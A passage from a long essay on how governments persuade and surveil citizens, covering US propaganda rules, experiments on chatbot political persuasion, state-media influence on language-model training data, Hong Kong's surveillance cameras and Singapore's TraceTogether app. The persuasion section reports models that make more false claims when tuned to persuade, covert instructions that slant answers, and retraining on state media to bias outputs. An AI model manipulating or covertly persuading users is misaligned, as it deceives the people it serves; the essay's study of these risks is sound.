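An official who knowingly breaks the Antideficiency Act faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000, and agencies must discipline those responsible. But GAO cannot prosecute or dismiss anyone. Prosecution falls to the Justice Department, whose lawyers had told agencies that they could ignore GAO's reading of the law. GAO also ruled on the Medicare videos only after they had aired. Still, McClellan's remark suggests that the embarrassment had some effect. The findings also gave legislators and voters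 a recognisable standard, which requires the government to identify itself as the source of messages it pays for.

### How far chatbots move opinions

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which the Medicare videos could not do. In December 2025, two teams published large experiments on how much difference this makes.

Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each chat with an AI model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Three rounds of messages moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The model was most persuasive with its candidate's opponents, and likely Trump voters moved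 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could change the views of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, averaging about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted ratings by about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

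Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a government with modest computing power could still get a highly persuasive model. One method was to train a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and made a small model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

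Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. When they combined the settings for maximum persuasion, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

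The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to fabricate information made it even less accurate but no more persuasive. In Lin's experiments, the models made more false claims for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones in all three countries.

The next year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that its advantage comes from making more claims in a few minutes. The AI also raised more than three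 times as much for charity as the canvassers did. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

This could give a government two advantages. It could time its messages so that a shift that fades within months might still decide a vote held the following week. It would also need far fewer accomplices. Spending fourteen minutes with each of 50 million adults would occupy about 5,800 canvassers for a year of 2,000 working hours, and any of them could take the script to a newspaper. With an AI system, only a few people would need to know the instructions.

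### What paid volunteers cannot show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and those in Lin's knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. A citizen who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has not given such consent and may never mention politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 people use it as normal for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that the shifts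 would be 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

The covert assistant rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Users who heard more of the arguments were no more persuaded by them. Users in this group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it.

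This is good evidence that one hidden instruction in a chatbot does little over two months, but weaker evidence about governments. The researchers deliberately kept the assistant subtle, did not train it to persuade, and told participants they were in a study. A company whose chatbot annoys people loses customers, but people cannot take their tax questions to another tax office. A state can also continue its persuasion for years, on several channels at once, while limiting what others can say. It can combine persuasion with the fear of losing a job, which no ethics board would let researchers test.

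The experiments also measured opinions, but a repressive government may not need to change opinions to prevent protest. People marched in Leipzig partly because they expected others to march. A government could discourage people from marching by persuading them that their neighbours were staying at home, even if their grievances remained. None of these experiments tested messages of that kind.

### Why restraint is hard to verify

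A government that wants to watch its population has to acquire data it would not otherwise hold, and an auditor can look for the intercepts, the purchase contracts and the database. But a government has innocent reasons to own almost everything it needs for persuasion. For example, a benefits office needs a chatbot to answer questions, and one sentence in the chatbot's instructions can make it speak well of the minister's pension plan.

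If this chatbot held a million conversations a month and slipped in a favourable remark as often as Velez's assistant did, it would make 34,000 such remarks, each worded differently and seen by one person. GAO could judge the Medicare videos because every viewer saw the same thing and the tapes survived. A pensioner who read one favourable sentence about a pension plan would have no grounds for complaint, and nobody outside the agency could see the other remarks.

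Velez and colleagues are more hopeful, since covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. That should work against an instruction that applies to everybody. It could fail if the agency slants only the answers to people whom its records mark as undecided voters in marginal districts, because the auditors' test accounts would not be marked that way.

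Even with every transcript, the auditor would have to decide what counts as manipulation. If someone asks whether a new pension law will leave her worse off, and the chatbot gives her eight accurate facts that all favour the law, officials can say that they informed her. If facts persuade better than emotional appeals, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the most effective propaganda may also be the hardest to distinguish from a public service. McClellan's defence of the Medicare videos rested on the same ambiguity. The people being persuaded cannot be relied on to notice falsehoods either. In the debaters' experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

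### Influence without a message

A government can also affect what a private company's chatbot tells people. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that believes popular chatbots lean left and orders companies to make their political answers reflect diverse viewpoints. The same wording could serve a fair attempt at balance or an effort to get kinder answers about the government. An official could also make the request by telephone to a company that has a government contract or faces an investigation, and the public would see only that the company had updated its product.

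Companies can alter answers on this scale. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. People noticed because the remarks were so out of place. They might have missed a slight change of emphasis in its answers about South African politics.

Sometimes a government does not need to make a request. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 per cent. They then trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 such documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model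 gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern, and human raters judged their Chinese answers more favourable than their English ones in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom. This cross-country result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal explanation plausible. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases more often than the models in the original study.

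### Archives, labels and records of pressure

An obvious remedy for private messages is to make them public. The Smith-Mundt Act did this on a small scale in 1948 by letting the press and Congress read what the government was telling foreigners. A modern law could require each agency to publish its chatbots' instructions, every change to them, and any message it sends in bulk. But publishing the conversations would expose people's private affairs. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the debaters' experiment, withholds most of its transcripts partly for that reason and partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. Cleared auditors would have to read a sample instead.

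An agency that wanted to deceive people would leave its covert messages out of the archive. But leaving out any official message would be illegal, so investigators who found such a message would not have to decide whether it was manipulative.

Labels would weaken persuasion less than people assume. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In Velez's study, people could tell that the open conversation was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded them far more than the hidden one. A label that names the sponsor may weaken persuasion more than one that names the technology. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue with people who held mistaken beliefs about economics, and found it less persuasive when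 participants thought it was politically biased. The better reason for labels is that voters can hold a government responsible only for messages they know it sent.

It would also help to forbid agencies to train models or select replies based on how much the replies change political opinions. Hackenburg's method needed tens of thousands of conversations with a measure of each person's views before and after, which an agency could hardly collect by accident. The ban should cover only political opinions, because health departments legitimately test which messages get people to stop smoking. It would not stop agencies from using ordinary commercial models, which persuade quite well after a one-line instruction to use facts.

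To limit government pressure on AI companies, a law could require officials to record and publish every request to change a model's answers, with a short delay where secrecy matters, and forbid them to tie contracts to favourable political content. American companies would have some legal protection if they refused such requests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects courts to find that the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover the development or the outputs of language models, though it regards the question as unsettled. Legal protection would help less if a company wanted the government's business. A register of requests would also miss influence through training data, which involves no request. Developers could limit the weight of state media in training data, and outsiders could compare a model's answers across languages, as Waight and her colleagues did.

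These rules all need an enforcer with more power than GAO. If GAO or a court could freeze funding for a messaging programme while it examined a complaint, the Justice Department's disagreement would matter much less. The president could dismiss a watchdog inside the executive branch.

### Emergencies

Governments have good reasons to persuade people. During an epidemic or a flood, officials need millions of people to act within hours, including some who don't want to. Strict rules can make officials timid. Supporters of the 2012 amendment complained that fear of breaking the Smith-Mundt ban had stopped legitimate communication with foreigners. GAO has always weighed the spending rule against agencies' need to explain their work. A chatbot could answer all of a frightened parent's questions, at any hour and in her own language. Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and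 colleagues cite nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

Very little of this requires secrecy. A flood warning works better when people know that it comes from the authorities, so the duty to sign messages could stay in force throughout an emergency. The rules on prior approval and archiving could allow a delay of a few days. Accuracy also matters more than usual, since people may act on the advice at once. An agency that tuned its chatbot for maximum persuasion could give more false medical information than one that tuned it for accuracy.

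The hard case is an emergency in which the public distrusts its government too much to heed a signed message. An unsigned one that seemed to come from a neighbour or local doctor might save lives in the short term. But if people later learned that the government had written it, they would have reason to doubt real neighbours and doctors in the next emergency, and they would know that the government was willing to deceive them for a cause it thought good enough. The government could instead openly ask doctors to speak for themselves, and accept that some would disagree with it.

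## Hong Kong since 1984: a promise backed by reputation

A court or an auditor can at least find that an American agency has unlawfully spied on citizens or deceived them, but Hong Kong's people had to rely on a promise from a state that no court could overrule. In the Joint Declaration of 19 December 1984, Britain agreed to hand Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, and China promised to leave the territory's way of life unchanged for 50 years. Hong Kong would keep its own laws, courts and currency, and its people would keep their freedoms, including those of speech, the press, assembly and correspondence. The central government would take charge only of defence and foreign affairs.

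Britain had little to bargain with. It held 92 per cent of Hong Kong's land on a lease that expired in 1997, and the rest could not survive alone. The UK government (1984) told residents that if they rejected the agreement, China would publish a plan of its own. The government also called the agreement legally binding and "the highest form of commitment between two sovereign states". But the agreement named no court to hear complaints and set no penalty for a breach. British and Chinese officials would meet in a Joint Liaison Group until 2000, but the group had no supervisory power.

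### What China stood to lose

Deng (1984), in *China Will Always Keep Its Promises*, told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, why he expected the promise to last. China's paramount leader said his country would need until the middle of the twenty-first century to approach the level of the developed countries. He argued that it could not get there without opening to the world, so a prosperous Hong Kong was in its vital interest. He thought a change of policy would become even less likely after that, because China would by then depend more on other countries. In line with this, Chinese leaders had ordered their supporters in Hong Kong not to alarm people, according to a confidential British brief, FCO's *Prime Minister's Visit to China and Hong Kong* (1984).

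Many residents hedged in case China broke its promise. After soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, around 60,000 people a year left Hong Kong in the early 1990s. Some came back once they had a foreign passport.

Deng was describing a reputational bargain. A ruler keeps such a promise as long as G, the gain from breaking it, is no more than db/(1−d), where b is the yearly benefit of being trusted and d is the weight he places on next year. Chan (2022) reports that Hong Kong's output was equivalent to 18 per cent of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3 per cent in 2020. As a rough measure, let b be 18 in 1997 and 3 in 2020, with d at 0.9. The largest gain Beijing would forgo to keep its promise then falls from 162 to 27. Beijing would therefore have had reason to forgo a gain of 100 in 1997 but not in 2020, even if its patience and its desire for control had not changed.

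Hong Kong's share of China's output exaggerates the decline in its importance, because the city matters to China mainly as a place to raise foreign money. But its stock market also came to depend less on foreigners. Mainland Chinese companies made up 16 per cent of the market's value in 1997 and about 80 per cent in 2022, and they are unlikely to leave over Beijing's restrictions on the press. The formula assumes that a ruler who breaks his word loses all of b. If Beijing expected to lose only a quarter of it, the limit in 2020 would have been about 7.

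### The security law and the penalties

In 2003, when Hong Kong's output was still about a tenth of the mainland's, half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the local government withdrew it. In 2019 the government proposed a bill to let Hong Kong extradite criminal suspects to the mainland. Ting's *Networked disobedience to smart city development* counts four marches of more than a million people between June 2019 and January 2020. The government withdrew this bill too, but the protests continued and became more violent.

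On 30 June 2020 China's legislature imposed a National Security Law on Hong Kong, bypassing the city's own legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It lets the chief executive, who heads the local government, choose which judges may hear these cases, and it brought mainland security officers into the city, outside the control of its courts. Britain called this a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. China replied that national security had always been the central government's responsibility, and its foreign ministry had already dismissed the declaration in 2017 as a historical document with no practical force. Britain's argument is stronger. The declaration made public order the responsibility of Hong Kong's own government and guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, yet in 2024 a Hong Kong court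 jailed 45 democrats under the security law over an unofficial primary election.

The shrinking economic stake was probably not the only reason Beijing gave way in 2003 but not in 2020. By 2020 China had a different leader, which is the type shift problem, and the later protests threatened Beijing more, which raised G.

The United States and Britain responded quickly. The United States ended Hong Kong's preferential trade status and sanctioned some of its officials. Britain opened a route to citizenship for people born under its rule, and well over 100,000 have moved. None of this changed the law. AMRO (2026), which monitors East Asian economies, puts Hong Kong's growth at 3.6 per cent in 2025 and 5.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, with finance recovering strongly. Some of that growth came from a worldwide electronics boom, so the penalties may have harmed the economy in ways these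 figures don't show.

They were also badly aimed. Ending trade preferences hurt businesses in Hong Kong more than officials in Beijing, and emigration removed many of the people most likely to protest. Beijing has honored most of the clauses that mattered to investors. Hong Kong is still a free port, money moves in and out, and its dollar is convertible. Beijing has probably been more careful with its promises to investors because they can move their money elsewhere within a day.

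### The smart lampposts

In the summer of 2019, as the protests grew, Hong Kong's government made a smaller promise about technology. It had just installed the first 50 of about 400 "smart lampposts", which had sensors for weather, air quality and traffic. Some also had cameras, and protesters suspected that the posts would be used to identify them.

Officials replied with specific assurances, reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong govt deactivates functions new smart lampposts amid privacy concerns* (2019). They said that the posts had no facial recognition, that nobody would pass the data to third parties for facial recognition, and that law enforcement agencies would receive none of it. The government also left three functions switched off: tracking vehicles' Bluetooth devices to measure their speed, reading licence plates, and filming people dumping industrial waste.

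OGCIO's *Multi-functional Smart Lampposts* (2019), a set of papers that the government's information technology office prepared for an expert committee, describes three reviews by independent consultants. They audited the hardware and software, tried to break into the wireless links and assessed the overall design, and found only minor faults. The privacy commissioner warned that software might one day sharpen a blurred face, and the office cut the traffic pictures to 320 by 240 pixels. But the consultants could test the posts only as they stood in 2019, and could not tell what a later government would attach to them. In January, before the protests, members of one district council had already asked to use the data to help prosecute traffic offences.

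On 23 August, the day before a march through the area, a police superintendent repeated that the posts would not collect personal data, according to *Police warn of criminal damage* (2019). She added that the maximum penalty for criminal damage was life imprisonment. The next day protesters sawed through a post, pulled it down with ropes and searched inside it for surveillance equipment. According to Ting, about 20 posts were damaged that summer. A company that supplied Bluetooth parts withdrew after activists published personal details of its employees and its directors' families.

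To find out why people disbelieved the government, Ting collected 169 threads, containing 14,787 posts, from a forum that protesters used to coordinate. In 79 threads, people claimed that the lampposts were helping the police to track protesters. In 81, they described the lampposts as part of a wider system of political control, often comparing it to social credit schemes on the mainland. No evidence emerged that the lampposts could recognise faces, so these claims were probably false in 2019.

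The protesters also had stronger reasons for distrust. In the South China Morning Post's *Why are Hong Kong protesters targeting lamp posts*, an anonymous researcher said that facial recognition can run on any video that is sharp enough. A promise about the lampposts therefore did little to rule out facial recognition on the computers that received their pictures. A campaign group complained that the government had not published enough technical detail, and the legislator Charles Mok wanted a public consultation instead of a committee behind closed doors. Above all, the government making the promise had just tried to send suspects to mainland courts, and people who no longer believed the promise of 1984 had little reason to believe its assurances about lampposts. A march organiser, Ventus Lau, claimed that people's private information was already being "extradited to China", as Inquirer's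 *China frees consulate staff as protesters target lampposts* reported.

In March 2020, the expert committee recommended an open process for approving each new use before installation and regular reviews by independent professionals, according to the Hong Kong government's *Government releases Multi-functional Smart Lampposts Technical Advisory Ad Hoc Committee Report*. It also recommended replacing the cameras and Bluetooth detectors with more private technology, such as thermal detectors or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This was the most convincing proposal, because a sensor that cannot capture faces is a small foreclosure guarantee that would hold even if nobody trusted the government.

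### Police cameras in 2026

The police built their own camera network instead. Ma (2024) reported in *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition* that the security secretary, Chris Tang, planned to add facial recognition to the police's street cameras, which then numbered 15, and called this "a natural trend". On 16 November 2026 the police switched on facial recognition across the network, now called SmartView. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, gives the police figure of more than 10,000 cameras, with 60,000 planned by 2028. The agency report in Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000.

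Some of the cameras hang on smart lampposts. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the network also reads licence plates, which restores a function the government switched off in 2019 to calm the public. An official could still defend the old assurance, since it described the devices installed at the time. But Ting records that the government had also said it had no plans to collect facial data in the future, and that statement was cheap talk.

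Under limits set by the police, only a small number of trained officers may use facial recognition, and a supervisor must approve each use. The system logs every search, and an officer must check any match before acting on it. The police delete footage within 31 days and facial recognition data within 180. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports, describes plans to connect shopping centres to the network by the end of the year. It also reports that by the end of October the police credited SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases, and that in a trial of facial recognition they found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half.

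The police make and enforce all of these limits. No judge approves a search for a face, and the police list safeguarding national security as one of the system's purposes, so an officer could lawfully use it to look for someone who had attended a banned gathering. The privacy commissioner has advised that people in public do not normally expect cameras to identify them, and that using cameras to do so needs strong justification. The police report that the commissioner saw no legal problem with connecting the shopping centres.

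### A body that can remove the ruler

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), analyses why even an autocrat's allies have reason to doubt his word. A leader needs captains to fight off rivals and recruits them by promising a share of the spoils. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep their share. Suppose that power is worth 100 a year to him and that he owes each of ten captains 5. If he cheats one captain and the other nine stay loyal, his chance of survival drops slightly, which lowers the expected value of his power by perhaps 3 a year. He saves 5, so he gains 2 overall. The captains can foresee this, so he can recruit only a few of them.

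A leader does better if he gathers his captains in a court, where each hears the others' complaints. If he cheats one, the rest will expect to be cheated too and stay home when the next rival attacks. He would be risking 100 to save 5, so he pays. Myerson concludes that an ambitious leader has a selfish reason to create a body that can bring him down, because he cannot attract enough support without it.

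Members of such a court defend one another's shares because any of them might be next, but they need not object when the ruler spies on everyone else, and they may benefit from it. A whole population cannot protect itself this way directly, because millions of people cannot hear each other's complaints and agree on a verdict. It can gain protection if its votes decide who sits in the court, or if members of the court need its help against one another. Hong Kong's population had little of either kind of protection. Beijing appoints the chief executive, and since 2021 a committee has vetted every candidate for the legislature. On the mainland, the legislature abolished the president's two-term limit in 2018, which removed a scheduled opportunity to replace him.

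Myerson's argument also depends on the leader needing captains. If machines provide more of his security, he needs fewer captains and has less reason to tolerate a court.

### China's rules on faces

China does have strict laws on personal data. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public security requires them. Operators must put up signs and, under a rule known as purpose limitation, may not use the images for anything else without consent. Under further rules that took effect in June 2025, businesses using facial recognition must offer another way to prove identity, may not put facial recognition cameras in places like hotel rooms and public toilets, and must register with the authorities once they hold 100,000 people's facial data.

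Citizens can enforce these rules against companies. Even before the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a law professor in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park that had required visitors to scan their faces, and the court ordered it to delete his data. The law also covers government bodies, but they need not notify people when that would hinder their work, and their superiors are mainly responsible for correcting them. The ministry in charge of the police helped write the 2025 rules. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a similar arrangement for recommendation algorithms, in which large platforms have had to file details of their systems with the state since 2022. None of these rules gives the public a way to inspect the state's own systems.

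Superiors can punish officials who misuse personal data, as happened in Zhengzhou, Henan province, in 2022. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a health code, and a red code barred them from travelling. When rural banks froze their customers' savings, local officials turned depositors' codes red to stop them from coming to protest. After a public outcry, the city's authorities disciplined five officials. This punishment depended on superiors choosing to act, and the national leadership has no superiors.

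These mainland laws do not apply in Hong Kong. The city's own privacy ordinance permits new uses of personal data to prevent or detect crime if its usual limits would hinder that work.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

If AI makes repression more effective, it raises G. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of events extracted from news reports, with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts by place and date. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

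It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy the most cameras tend to be those that expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues got round this by using the weather, since more people protest when it is good and it has nothing to do with local politics. If facial recognition deters protest, good weather should produce less unrest in places whose police had already bought a lot of the technology than in other places. They found this pattern, and it remained when they allowed for differences in local wealth.

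The result relies on news reports, which miss much of China's unrest, and police who become better at controlling protest may also become better at keeping it out of the news. A local government that buys facial recognition may also tighten control in other ways at the same time. Still, it is hard to see why good weather would have less effect on protest in those places unless something was discouraging people from taking to the streets.

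The study also found that companies that won these contracts went on to write more software for commercial customers as well as for the government, and were more likely to export. Here, repression seems to have helped an industry that China wanted to build, whereas Deng's argument assumed that China would harm its own development by closing itself off.

### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, questions whether AI serves autocrats as well as this suggests. It describes a dilemma in which a system tuned to miss fewer opponents flags more harmless people, and vice versa. Having officials check each alert reduces the mistakes but gives up the speed that made the system attractive. The paper argues that governments in China swing between the two errors. Three years of rigid pandemic controls ended in protests across the country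 in November 2022, where people held up blank sheets of paper. Beijing dropped most of the controls within weeks, while the police detained some of the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can remove this problem, because dissidents are so rare that false alarms will always outnumber them. This is overstated, since a system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people in a million, and a few officers could check those in a week. AI could also do much of the checking. Their other reasons are better. People learn which behaviour attracts attention and stop doing it, so past data becomes a poor guide. Local officials report what their superiors want to hear, and better software trained on false reports will still give false answers.

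They accept that AI is much better at confirming who someone is when the police already have a photograph. SmartView does this, so officers don't have to predict who will protest. They can search footage of an illegal march for faces afterwards. In 2019 Hong Kong's protesters hid behind masks and umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras, and that October the government banned masks at protests. The calibration dilemma therefore limits the hunt for unknown dissidents much more than the punishment of known ones. This may explain how *AI-tocracy* could find an effect even though prediction works badly. People who expect the police to identify them afterwards may stay at home, even if no algorithm has marked them as a risk.

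Identification also has limits when very many people protest at once. Anastasopoulos and Lian point to Iran, which installed cameras to catch women breaking its dress code. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated there anyway, in every province, and the regime survived by shooting at them. It needed people willing to fire, which the authorities in Leipzig could not count on.

### When reputation restrains a state

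Beijing's different treatment of investors and residents suggests that a state has most reason to keep its word to people who can see a breach and can quickly withdraw something it needs. Hong Kong's residents saw the breach, but by 2020 Beijing needed them much less than it had in 1997. Their main sanction was to leave, which meant giving up their homes and left Beijing with fewer critics. A war or an uprising makes reputation a weaker restraint, as it did under the Stuarts, because a frightened government cares less about what people will think of it in ten years.

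Advanced AI could do to many populations what China's growth did to Hong Kong. If it lowers b and raises G, the promise can fail even though nobody in office has become more hostile. The change may also be much faster than the 23 years it took in Hong Kong. Deng argued that China would depend more on other countries as it grew richer, which was reasonable in 1984. A government could make the same argument about AI today, since it needs foreign chips and customers. But foreigners who can punish a government do not necessarily care how it treats its own people, and in 2020 those who did care imposed penalties that Beijing could easily bear.

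A population that still has something to withhold would therefore do better to bargain for limits that are hard to reverse than for a long promise. In Hong Kong, such a limit could have been a ban on connecting street cameras to one network, checked by outside inspectors. The committee's proposal for the lampposts was a step in that direction, because lidar cannot recognise a face no matter who governs the city. But it was too narrow, because it covered only the lampposts' own sensors and left the police free to fix cameras to the same posts.

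## Singapore's contact-tracing data, 2020 to 2021: a promise and a design

Hong Kong's expert committee wanted sensors that could not capture a face, so that people would not have to trust whoever ran them. In March 2020, the month the committee reported, Singapore released TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded whom its users had been near. Singapore's government asked people to trust its promise about how it would use the records. Many other countries soon adopted a design that kept such records from the government.

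Contact tracers look for people whom an infected person may have exposed, and tell them to get tested or stay at home. Interviewing infected people is slow and misses strangers, since few people can name the passengers who sat near them on a bus. A phone app can record these encounters automatically.

### How TraceTogether worked

Tang (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing*, sets out the steps. When someone installed the app, it sent their phone number to the health ministry, which replied with a permanent pseudonym and kept the pair in a database. The ministry then turned the pseudonym into a series of temporary codes, one for each period of time. If ID is the pseudonym, t the period and K a secret key that only the ministry held, each code was

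Enc(ID, t; K),

where Enc is a method of encryption that only the holder of K can reverse.

Each phone broadcast its current code over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. It also stored the codes it received from other phones for 25 days, along with each signal's strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. A user who tested positive uploaded the list. The ministry decrypted each code, looked up the phone number and called the person. Users had little choice about uploading, because refusing to help the ministry map one's movements is a crime in Singapore, as Cho, Ippolito and Yu (2020) point out in *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19*.

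The codes hid users from one another but not from the ministry. A stranger who recorded a code could not tell whose it was, and the code soon changed. Cho and colleagues add that the government could in theory have followed people without any uploads, by putting Bluetooth receivers in public places and looking up the codes they detected, though they saw no reason to think it did.

A large outbreak would have told the ministry a great deal about who knew whom. Two phones that meet both record the meeting, so the ministry learns of it if either owner uploads. If a share f of users upload, and infection strikes at random, the ministry learns of a share

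1 − (1 − f)²

of all recent meetings. With 1 per cent of users uploading, that is about 2 per cent of meetings. With 10 per cent it is 19, and with 30 per cent it is 51. The true share would be somewhat lower, because people tend to infect those they meet.

### An assurance that was already wrong

On 5 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, told Parliament that the app's data "is only used for contact tracing". His reply, *TraceTogether Programme* (2020), also promised that only a small group of health officials would see it. By then 1.5 million people had downloaded the app. Because the app worked poorly on iPhones, the government did not make it compulsory and instead developed a wearable token that did the same job. According to the South China Morning Post, Balakrishnan repeated the assurance to journalists that month and added that there was no electronic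 tagging or location tracking.

The police had already requested TraceTogether data in May, according to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site. They were investigating the death of Tay Rui Hao, a 38-year-old man who was stabbed while jogging on 10 May. The data probably came from his phone. The suspect had not installed the app, so the police learned nothing useful from the data.

The police had relied on section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains that the section lets a police officer order anyone with access to data on a computer to produce a copy, if the officer considers the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. A sergeant could give such an order without a judge's approval. The section applied to all kinds of data, so it covered TraceTogether from the day of its release, although nobody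 had written it with contact tracing in mind.

In late October, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure the police could not use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the code applied and that the police had already used it once. According to Mothership, he then spent weeks discussing with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. The public heard nothing until 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told a member of Parliament that the police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether's (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The app's privacy statement changed the same day.

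During those two months the government was pressing people to join. The share of residents taking part was about 50 per cent in early December and reached 70 per cent on 21 December, according to the opposition leader, Singh (2021). It was 78 per cent on 5 January, when Balakrishnan explained himself to Parliament. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) he said that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, and that the police could obtain bank and phone records in the same way. Roughly a quarter of the population had therefore signed up between the minister learning that his promise was wrong and correcting it.

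Singh reported that some Singaporeans found this explanation hard to believe, because officials in the home affairs ministry must have known what their own police could do. People who relied on the promise could not have told whether it was careless or dishonest. The government had published the app's code, but this did not help. Programmers could use the code to confirm that the app recorded no locations, but not to find out what the police could demand from its records.

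### Few people asked to leave

There was a public outcry after the disclosure, but in the following month only 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined the programme. By 1 February more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a token.

These figures are weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because people were under pressure to take part. *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (The Vibes, 2021) attributes the rise partly to the government's decision to make TraceTogether compulsory for entering some places. Anyone who deleted their data and left the programme risked being shut out of those places. Members of Parliament also asked about people who installed the app but stopped it from working, and neither figure includes them.

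### The law of February 2021

The government admitted its error on 8 January and promised a law. It introduced the bill on 1 February under an urgent procedure, and Parliament passed it the next day. Under the *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), public bodies could use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, except that the police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious crime. These included murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug offences that carry the death penalty. These limits overrode any other law, including section 20. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$20,000. Once the pandemic ended, the government had to stop collecting the data and delete it.

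Ministers defended the exceptions with examples of serious crimes. Balakrishnan asked which member of Parliament would refuse to unlock a token if the parents of a kidnapped child begged the police to do so. Tan described a terrorist attack in which the data might identify the rest of the group.

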